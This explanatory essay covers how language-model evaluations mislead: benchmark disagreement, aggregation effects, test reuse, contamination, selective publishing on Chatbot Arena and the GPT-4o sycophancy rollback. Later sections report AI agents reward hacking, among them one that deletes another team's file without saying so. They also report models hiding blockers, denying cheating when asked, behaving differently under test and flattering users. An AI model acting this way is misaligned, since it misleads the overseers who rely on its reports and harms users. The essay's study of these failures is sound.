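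*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranks 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compares the rankings using Kendall's tau. For any two benchmarks, tau is the share of model pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks disagreed about which model was better in roughly 24% of pairs, ignoring ties. Benchmarks of the same skill agreed only slightly more, with an average of 0.55 between the two mathematics tests. Someone looking up the best model for mathematics could get different answers depending on which test they consulted.

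Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same preparation. Before each test, they trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's own training data. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. Average tau rose to 0.76, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell to about 12%. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and reached 0.84 for the two mathematics tests.

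To check whether the fine-tuning itself created the agreement by making the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models before fine-tuning, by how well each predicted ordinary text written after its release. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. Their order therefore seems to reflect something they already had before fine-tuning. For models with instruction training, the average tau was only 0.51, so the check gives much weaker support for the kind of model that most products use.

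After equal preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on that factor. This suggests that rankings carry over when models differ mainly in one general ability, because almost any test will then put them in the same order. The order will depend on the test if each model has its own strengths.

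### Choosing a finished product

Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's potential, while testing models without further training shows how ready they are to use. A company that plans to fine-tune a model should compare candidates after fine-tuning, since the model that performs best now may not perform best then.

A shop that will use the model as it comes, by contrast, will benefit if a candidate has already learned from thousands of customer-service conversations. But if the candidate leads a public ranking because its training data was full of multiple-choice questions, that advantage won't help with refunds. The shop can't tell from the ranking which advantage a candidate has, so its best test is to run the unmodified candidates on its own refund conversations.

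Zhang and colleagues argue against relying on a benchmark picked for being close to the intended use, because benchmarks of the same skill give conflicting results and no benchmark matches an application exactly. Both are good reasons not to choose from a public leaderboard. The second also applies to a private suite, but less strongly, because the shop can at least write conversations that follow its own policy.

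The experiment also provides little evidence about products like the refund assistant. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), far fewer than leading models, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Many commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning, so customers often can't run this comparison.

Unequal preparation can also arise inside a company. Suppose the shop has spent six months adjusting its prompt to one model, then tries a newer model with the same prompt and finds that it scores 3 points lower. That is a good reason not to switch today, but it doesn't show that the newer model is worse for refunds, because the prompt was adjusted only for the older one. A fairer comparison, based on Salaudeen and Hardt's equal budgets, would be for a developer to spend a day adapting the prompt to each model, using conversations that aren't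 in the suite, and then test both.

### Combining many tasks into one ranking

Most comparisons of language models combine many tests, and the method of combining them can change the models' order. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking of the models. For example, HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, ranks a model by its win rate, which is how often it beats another model on a task.

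In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have all the properties people would want. In Zhang and Hardt's version, a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models and uses only their rankings. It can't meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the result regardless of the others.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
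- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models take part.
- The method works for any combination of rankings.

Win rates violate the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a fourth model, S, joins three others:

| Number of tasks | Order of P, Q and R | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
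| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

With three models, P and Q tie at ten wins each. P beats Q on six tasks and R on four, while Q beats P on three and R on seven. A fourth model, S, loses to Q on every task, so nobody would choose it over Q. But adding S gives Q nine more wins and P only six, so Q now leads by 19 to 16, even though P and Q themselves haven't changed. Zhang and Hardt found the same effect in HELM's real results. When they added the weaker models to a ranking of only the top fifth, the order of the leaders changed.

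Averages avoid this problem, because adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But they give more weight to tests with widely spread scores, so an error that preserves the order of the models within one test can still change their overall order. Suppose model X scores 90% and 60% on two tests with yes-or-no questions, and model Y scores 80% and 72%. Y leads on average, by 76% to 75%. If half the answers in the second test's key become random, the scores on that test fall to 55% and 61%, and X leads on average by 72.5% to 70.5%. The error affects both models in the same way, and Y is still ahead on the second test. But Y's lead there has shrunk from 12 points to 6, while X's 10-point lead on the first test hasn't changed.

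Across 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the rankings of the models differed from task to task, the more easily irrelevant changes like these could alter the final ranking. A benchmark whose tasks all produce the same ranking is very stable, but it provides little more information than one of those tasks would.

The choice of tests also matters most at the top of a ranking. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking based on six benchmarks, one of which, MMLU-Pro, measures nearly the same thing as another. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall ranking (tau of 0.946), but the leading model fell to fourth. The researchers also gave the six benchmarks random weights 10,000 times. The leader changed in 38% of these trials, and 23 models came first at least once.

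No method of combining results across tasks is best in every respect. Win rates have the flaw Arrow's theorem predicts, but Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, found them the hardest to manipulate by training on test data. On one suite of 24 tasks, a chosen model typically had to be trained on 22 to rank first by win rate, compared with 13 to rank first by average.

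### When the order depends on the mix of cases

The shop has only two versions to compare, so no third model can upset the order. It still has to decide how much each kind of conversation counts. Suppose that the results had come out differently from those above, and that each version had its own strength:

| | Simple refunds | Disputed refunds |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 95% | 60% |
| B passes | 90% | 75% |

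If 80% of the conversations in the suite are simple, A scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% and B scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87%. If half are simple, A scores 77.5% and B scores 82.5%. The ranking reverses even though neither version has changed and the grading is sound.

If s is the share of simple cases, A's lead in points is 5s − 15(1 − s), or 20s − 15. A is therefore ahead if more than three quarters of the cases are simple, and B is ahead if fewer are. A team that wrote half its tasks about disputes because it found them more interesting would choose B, even if four in five real customers had simple requests.

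The shop can find the real share of disputes in its records and weight the two pass rates accordingly. It should also ask whether that share will last. If disputes double after the holidays, to 40% of cases, B will do better than A for as long as that continues. Failures also differ in cost. A botched dispute may lose the shop a customer, while a botched simple refund may only need a second message. If a failed dispute costs the shop twice as much as a failed simple refund, B is the better choice even with 80% simple cases, because A's failures cost 0.8 × 5 + 2 × 0.2 × 40 = 20 units per hundred conversations and B's cost 0.8 × 10 + 2 × 0.2 × 25 = 18.

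If one version is better at both kinds of case, it scores higher whatever the mix of cases, so this kind of reversal can't happen. The better ImageNet designs may have been in that position, if they improved on most kinds of image at once. But a change to a product may help with one kind of request and hurt another, as the flips between versions show.

### A newer model that was better and worse

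A comparison that OpenAI published in November 2026 had mixed results of this kind. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

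Averaging these tests would put one model first, but which one would depend on how many tests of each kind OpenAI included. A company that lets the model act on its own systems might care most about improper actions and prefer the new model. Someone who hands over a long task and reads only the final summary might care more about the missing file. The choice also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions, so a developer who uses the model without those instructions may see more of them than a Codex user does.

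Greater capability did not guarantee that users liked the model either. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and reports that most of the feedback was negative. That is one writer's reading of public reactions, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making the models nice to work with.

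One possible error may not cancel in the comparison, even if both models are run on identical tasks with identical graders. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that the newer model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model can notice a test without acting differently. But if models behave better when they notice a test, and the newer model notices more often, then the tests overstate its good behaviour by more than the older one's.

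## What happens to a score once people or models work to raise it?

Version B of the refund assistant passed 178 of the shop's 200 conversations. Suppose a developer reads the 22 failures and adds a line to the prompt for each one, and the resulting version D passes 196. Customers may see little of that improvement, because the new lines were written to fix 22 particular conversations and most customers will bring different problems.

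In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes both.

Products with higher evaluation scores tend to be better. This can remain true when a team works to raise its score, because fixing real faults also improves the product. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong. But the link between score and quality weakens when there are easier ways to raise the score than fixing faults. A team can tune its product to the test tasks, test material can get into a model's training data, a developer can publish only its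 best results, or a model can satisfy the grader without doing the task.

### Tuning against the same tasks

To find out how much of D's improvement is real, the shop could write 200 new conversations in the same way as the old ones and run both versions on them. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Old conversations | New conversations |
|---|---|---|
| B passes | 89% | 88% |
| D passes | 98% | 90% |

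D scored 8 points lower on the new conversations than on the old ones, but B's scores suggest that the new conversations are only about a point harder. D's gain over B was 9 points on the old conversations and 2 on the new ones, so most of it came from lines that fit the old conversations in particular.

Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when a developer chooses each new version after seeing how earlier ones did on the same tasks. The usual margins of error assume that nobody did this. Testing many versions does limited harm if the team fixes them in advance. By a standard formula, one version's score on 1,000 random tasks will be within 4.3 points of its true value with 95% confidence. If the team tests 1,000 such versions on those tasks, all the scores will be within 7.3 points of their true values with the same confidence.

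Adaptive reuse can do much more damage. In a contest with 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret, a contestant could submit 100 sheets of random answers and see each sheet's score. The contestant could then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answer each question by majority vote across the 100 sheets. The combined sheet would score about 60%. With 1,000 random sheets it would score about 79%, although the contestant knows nothing about the subject and would still get about 50% on new questions.

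Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed that a leaderboard show a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the previous best. With a margin of 2 points, the displayed score can rise at most about 50 times, so the contestant learns little however many sheets they submit. Under this rule, a contestant using the random-guessing attack could not tell most of the 48% sheets from the 51% sheets.

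Blum and Hardt proved that, with k submissions and n test items, the error in the best score shown by the Ladder is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with √k, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies it by 10. The same increase multiplies the Ladder's bound by only about 1.4. The protection still requires a large test, since halving the bound takes eight times as many items. It also weakens if one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

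The Ladder wouldn't protect a developer who reads transcripts, because a transcript reveals far more than a score. The shop could apply the rule only to a separate set of conversations that its developers never see.

Reusing a test set has done less harm in practice than theory says it could. When Blum and Hardt tried their method on submissions from a real contest on the competition website Kaggle, they found little overfitting to begin with. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. CIFAR-10 still ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet, and the order also stayed nearly the same on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Hardt thinks researchers were mostly lucky that reuse did so little harm.

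That finding should reassure a team that uses its suite only to choose between products, provided none of them has been tuned on the tasks more than the others. A shop that has spent two years comparing unmodified models on the same private conversations is in roughly that position. The finding doesn't apply to a team that needs the score itself, for instance to meet a release threshold, or to a comparison between a heavily tuned version and an untuned one. D stayed ahead of B on the new conversations, but its lead shrank from 9 points to 2, and a 2-point lead on 200 tasks could easily be luck.

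### Test material in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, which may include public tests and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it. A contaminated model may repeat an answer from its training data, so a correct response doesn't show that it could have solved the problem without having seen the answer.

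Training on material similar to a test can also raise the score, even if the material contains none of the test's exact questions. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same total amount of data, but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts like the ones people type there. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. Scores on other tasks improved little, so the training had mostly prepared the model for this kind of test.

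In its reply to the paper, Arena, as the website is now called, objects that a language model grades the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair objection to applying the result to the website. But most product suites, like ArenaHard, are fixed sets of tasks, often graded by a model, so the experiment is a reasonable warning for them.

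The shop's private conversations are less likely than a public benchmark to end up in a model's training data, but it can still happen. If the shop wrote some tasks from last year's complaints and then trains its model on last year's customer messages, the training data will include material from the test. Each run of the suite also sends the tasks to the model provider, so the shop should check whether its contract allows the provider to train on them.

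### Publishing only the best result

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, ignoring ties.

Singh and colleagues collected contests from Arena between January and March 2025 and found that developers were testing unreleased models under false names. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Developers could publish only the score of the variant they released and keep the other results private. The researchers call this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena says that it published its testing rules in March 2024 and lets any developer submit variants as capacity allows.

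Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the winner usually had good luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice. It scored 1069 under one name and 1052 under the other, with four other models in between. Arena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise.

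The two sides disagree about how much picking the best of several variants raises a score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 variants is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to what chance in the votes would produce. The larger figures are plausible only if voters really prefer some variants to others.

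Arena is right that the effect of luck fades as new votes come in after release, but the effect of a real difference in voters' preferences remains. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is true as long as people vote for the answers that serve them best, but the overly flattering GPT-4o update gives some reason to doubt that they do.

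Fresh votes also don't help if the tested model isn't the one people can use. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version Meta released to the public.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena's business depends on people trusting its rankings.

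Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, began to mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The score stayed provisional until the released model received 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). Arena also promised a public list of retired models. By April 2026, it treated any score based on votes from before release as preliminary, however many variants the developer had tested (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A developer that wants a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

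Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every variant and limiting private tests, for example to three at a time. Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple variants, and only they receive the private results. A reader of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether the top model was the only one its developer tried or the best of 30.

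The shop faces the same problem if a supplier advertises an assistant that passes 94% of some test. The shop should ask how many configurations the supplier tried, and test the one it would receive on its own conversations.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

A model can also raise its own score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds a shortcut that satisfies the grader or the stated goal without doing the task as intended. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents do this. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results from across the range of 20 models:

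| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed the run.

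The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't rank models with similar rates, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so an agent might cheat more or less often on another company's tasks. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

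Different cheating rates can distort a comparison. Suppose two agents can each do 80% of a suite's tasks honestly. On the other 20%, one cheats 1% of the time and the other 60%, and the grader never notices. The first scores 80.2% and the second 92%, so the agent that a company should trust less ranks higher.

Instructions and examples affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted and 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. An evaluation harness that leaves old transcripts where agents can read them may therefore spread cheating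 from one trial to the next.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks, and all five took shortcuts that the rules banned. When the institute asked about it afterwards, the models admitted doing wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

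Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### What the remedies cost

The shop could keep some of its conversations away from the developers. A colleague would run them only before a release and report the overall score, or just whether the new version had beaten the old one by a set margin. This reveals whether the developers have tuned the product to the conversations they can see. Because the held-back conversations don't change, their scores stay comparable from one release to the next, but the conversations slowly go out of date as customers and policies change. If the developers read the failures to fix them, those conversations are no longer held back and the shop has to replace them.

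Holding back tasks also leaves fewer for everyday use, and a small held-back set gives an imprecise score. With 60 conversations and a pass rate of 89%, the standard error is about 4 points. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks or repeat the measurement. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data, but readers then have to trust its scenarios and grading. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of how they test.

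Replacing tasks regularly limits how much tuning and contamination can raise a score, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If B scored 89% last year and a new version scores 86% on this year's conversations, the product may be worse or the conversations may be harder. The shop can find out by running B on the new conversations too. If B now scores 82%, the new version is 4 points better. The shop can no longer do this once the model's developer retires the model behind B.

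Arena gets new prompts every day and has had to make adjustments of this kind. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new source, contests that start partway through an ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that these contests involve longer and harder prompts and warns that scores might shift slightly. The new votes also had biases, including one toward the answer on the left, and Arena corrected for them in its calculations.

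Better graders make cheating harder. Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the exact steps it took, and designing tasks so that an agent can pass only by solving the problem. The grader has to check for unwanted changes as well as the intended result. In the storage example, it would have to confirm that the other teams' files were still there. The shop also needs to check the transcript for violations that leave the records correct, such as a refund issued without confirmation.

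Any change to a grader makes new scores incomparable with old ones, but this is easier to fix than a change of tasks. If the shop has saved the transcripts and final records, it can apply the new grader to old trials without running the old version again. Similarly, when Arena changed how it measures agents' use of the command line in October 2026, it said it would publish recalculated past scores. The old measure counted only how quickly an agent recovered from errors, so an agent that made none got no credit. Many models' scores shifted under the new measure.

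Reading transcripts can reveal cheating that no grader was designed to catch. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, but it acknowledges that this is slow and that reviewers may disagree. A small sample can also miss rare cheating. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of trials, a random sample of 50 transcripts has only about a 33% chance of including a case.

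A language model can read every transcript instead. The UK's AI Security Institute used one to monitor for cheating, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases that people had found. The institute treats its results as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cheating. If the shop improved its monitor, it would have to run the new version on the old transcripts before comparing cheating rates, as it would with any grader.

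## When the scores look good and expert testers are uneasy, which should decide?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in offline evaluations, and users in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

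### How the update came to flatter people

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the developers include and how they weight them.

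The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

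An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business idea. The main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

0.4(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.4 − 0.9w

One change that raises w from 0 to 0.25 cuts the honest answer's lead from 0.4 to 0.175. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.5 and puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. A team that tested each change separately would have seen the honest answer ahead both times.

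*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with the thumbs buttons. At the refund shop, a customer may click thumbs-up because the assistant called his complaint perfectly reasonable, while a colleague who reads the transcript later has no such reason to be pleased.

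### The review and the launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update before releasing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test.

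| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
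| Expert testing | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers thought it slightly off |

OpenAI calls the expert testing "vibe checks". Experienced designers who know the Model Spec well talk at length with each new model, looking for problems that the other checks might miss. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

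The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they could have been worried about it without recording it as a finding about HH.

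OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because the users who had tried it responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

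The previous version, GG, had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't roll back further than GG because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A paired comparison could have shown that HH flattered people more than GG did, but not that GG's level of flattery was acceptable.

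### Two tests that failed for different reasons

None of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The company was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI could have found the missing test by checking whether each of its own rules had one.

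Writing such a test isn't especially hard. For example, the shop could have a simulated customer ask how long she has to return an item, when the correct answer is 30 days. In a second conversation, another simulated customer could insist that it's 60 days and get annoyed. An assistant that answers the first customer correctly but gives in to the second is telling customers what they want to hear.

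The A/B test had a different fault, which adding tasks would not have fixed. It measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, and flattery can make both more likely. Testing with more users would only have made those measurements more precise. The test also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings as evidence that the model was good.

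In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to relying too much on short-term feedback, without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But a rise in daily use isn't clear evidence that users are better off. OpenAI and MIT had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that the use did harm, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more.

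The A/B test may have been right about what users liked, despite the complaints after launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, and most of the others may have been content. Lambert raises the possibility that the new model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case the average rating would have been accurate but would still have hidden the conversations in which flattery could do the most damage.

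### How much a tester's unease is worth

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert quotes a rule of thumb from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos explains that the data are usually accurate but measure the wrong thing.

This fits the GPT-4o case well. Lambert estimates that OpenAI's checks produced something like hundreds of separate signals. Good scores in mathematics and coding are no evidence about flattery, however many there are, though having so many makes it easy to believe that they cover everything. The testers were the only people in the review whose reports bore on flattery. They could compare a whole conversation with the Model Spec and notice something that nobody had written a test for. OpenAI treated the scores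 and the testers' reports as conflicting evidence on the same question, and went with the larger number of signals.

There is also good reason to be cautious about letting testers overrule the scores. A developer can't tell from "slightly off" what to fix, and a concern about tone may be a matter of taste. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o. Experts considered it safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Testers who shared those users' taste might have blocked an improvement if they had had a veto.

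Hindsight may also make testers look more reliable than they are. People remember the warning about HH because it proved right, and companies have little reason to publicise releases that went well despite testers' unease. Lambert writes that models often seem odd during AI development, and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. Many programmers still considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because of hallucinations and strange behaviour, but he considers its problems minor by comparison.

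A team needs to know how often testers are uneasy about releases that turn out fine. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate releases have a serious fault that the tests miss, and that testers are uneasy about 8 of those 10 but also about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Their unease is then justified in 8 of 35 cases, or 23% of the time. If the team blocks every release that makes testers uneasy, it stops 8 bad releases and 27 good ones. That is worth doing only if shipping a faulty release does more than about 3.4 times (27/8) as much harm as holding back a sound one. If testers are uneasy about only 5 of the sound releases, their unease is justified 62% of the time, and blocking makes sense even if a faulty release does slightly less harm than a needless delay.

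Few teams could fill in these numbers today. Teams could start by recording each tester's verdict before launch, whether favourable or not, and later comparing it with what users reported.

In the meantime, a short delay is less drastic than a veto and can settle many of these cases. The Model Behavior team's complaint, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it, was specific enough to test. OpenAI could have given both versions a set of weak ideas and counted how often each praised them. If HH had praised weak ideas 30 percentage points more often than GG, and the two had differed on 40% of the prompts, about 30 prompts would usually have been enough to detect the difference.

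When testers can't put their concern into words, they can pick out the conversations that bothered them. Colleagues can then compare the two versions' replies to the same prompts without knowing which version wrote which. If they see no difference, the launch can go ahead. If they do, the team can start building a new test from those prompts. OpenAI had more reason than most companies to accept a delay of a few days, since the update was supposed to be subtle and would reach all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

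### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block on the strength of rough measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch
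- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a version early and comment on it
- explain the known limitations of every update, however small

When OpenAI promised to block launches, it didn't specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides when they disagree with one another.

OpenAI's later models did behave better in this respect. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This is evidence that OpenAI worked on the problem, but not that a tester's objection has ever stopped a launch, though outsiders would seldom hear of a launch that OpenAI called off.

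But that same October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because people came back to it daily, so a similar measure was still influencing the company's decisions six months later.

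The more recent launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, fits some of the promises. OpenAI told users that the model had failed to report obstacles, but did not treat this fault as a reason to hold the model back.

### The dispute among product builders

Smaller companies face a similar choice when they decide how much work to put into an evaluation suite and how much to rely on employees who use the product all day, a practice known as dogfooding. Some successful teams have relied almost entirely on dogfooding.

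One of them makes Amp, a coding agent. "We don't have any set evals," its lead engineer, Thorsten Ball, said in *Amp* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview. Ball had built evaluation suites before and likes them, but Amp has to work with many kinds of code, prompts and tasks, and he called a suite for all of that "a time investment that we cannot afford with everything changing". About eight people worked on the core product, and they released new versions around 15 times a day. If he changed the system prompt in the morning, he said, colleagues would be asking by evening why the agent kept calling a particular tool.

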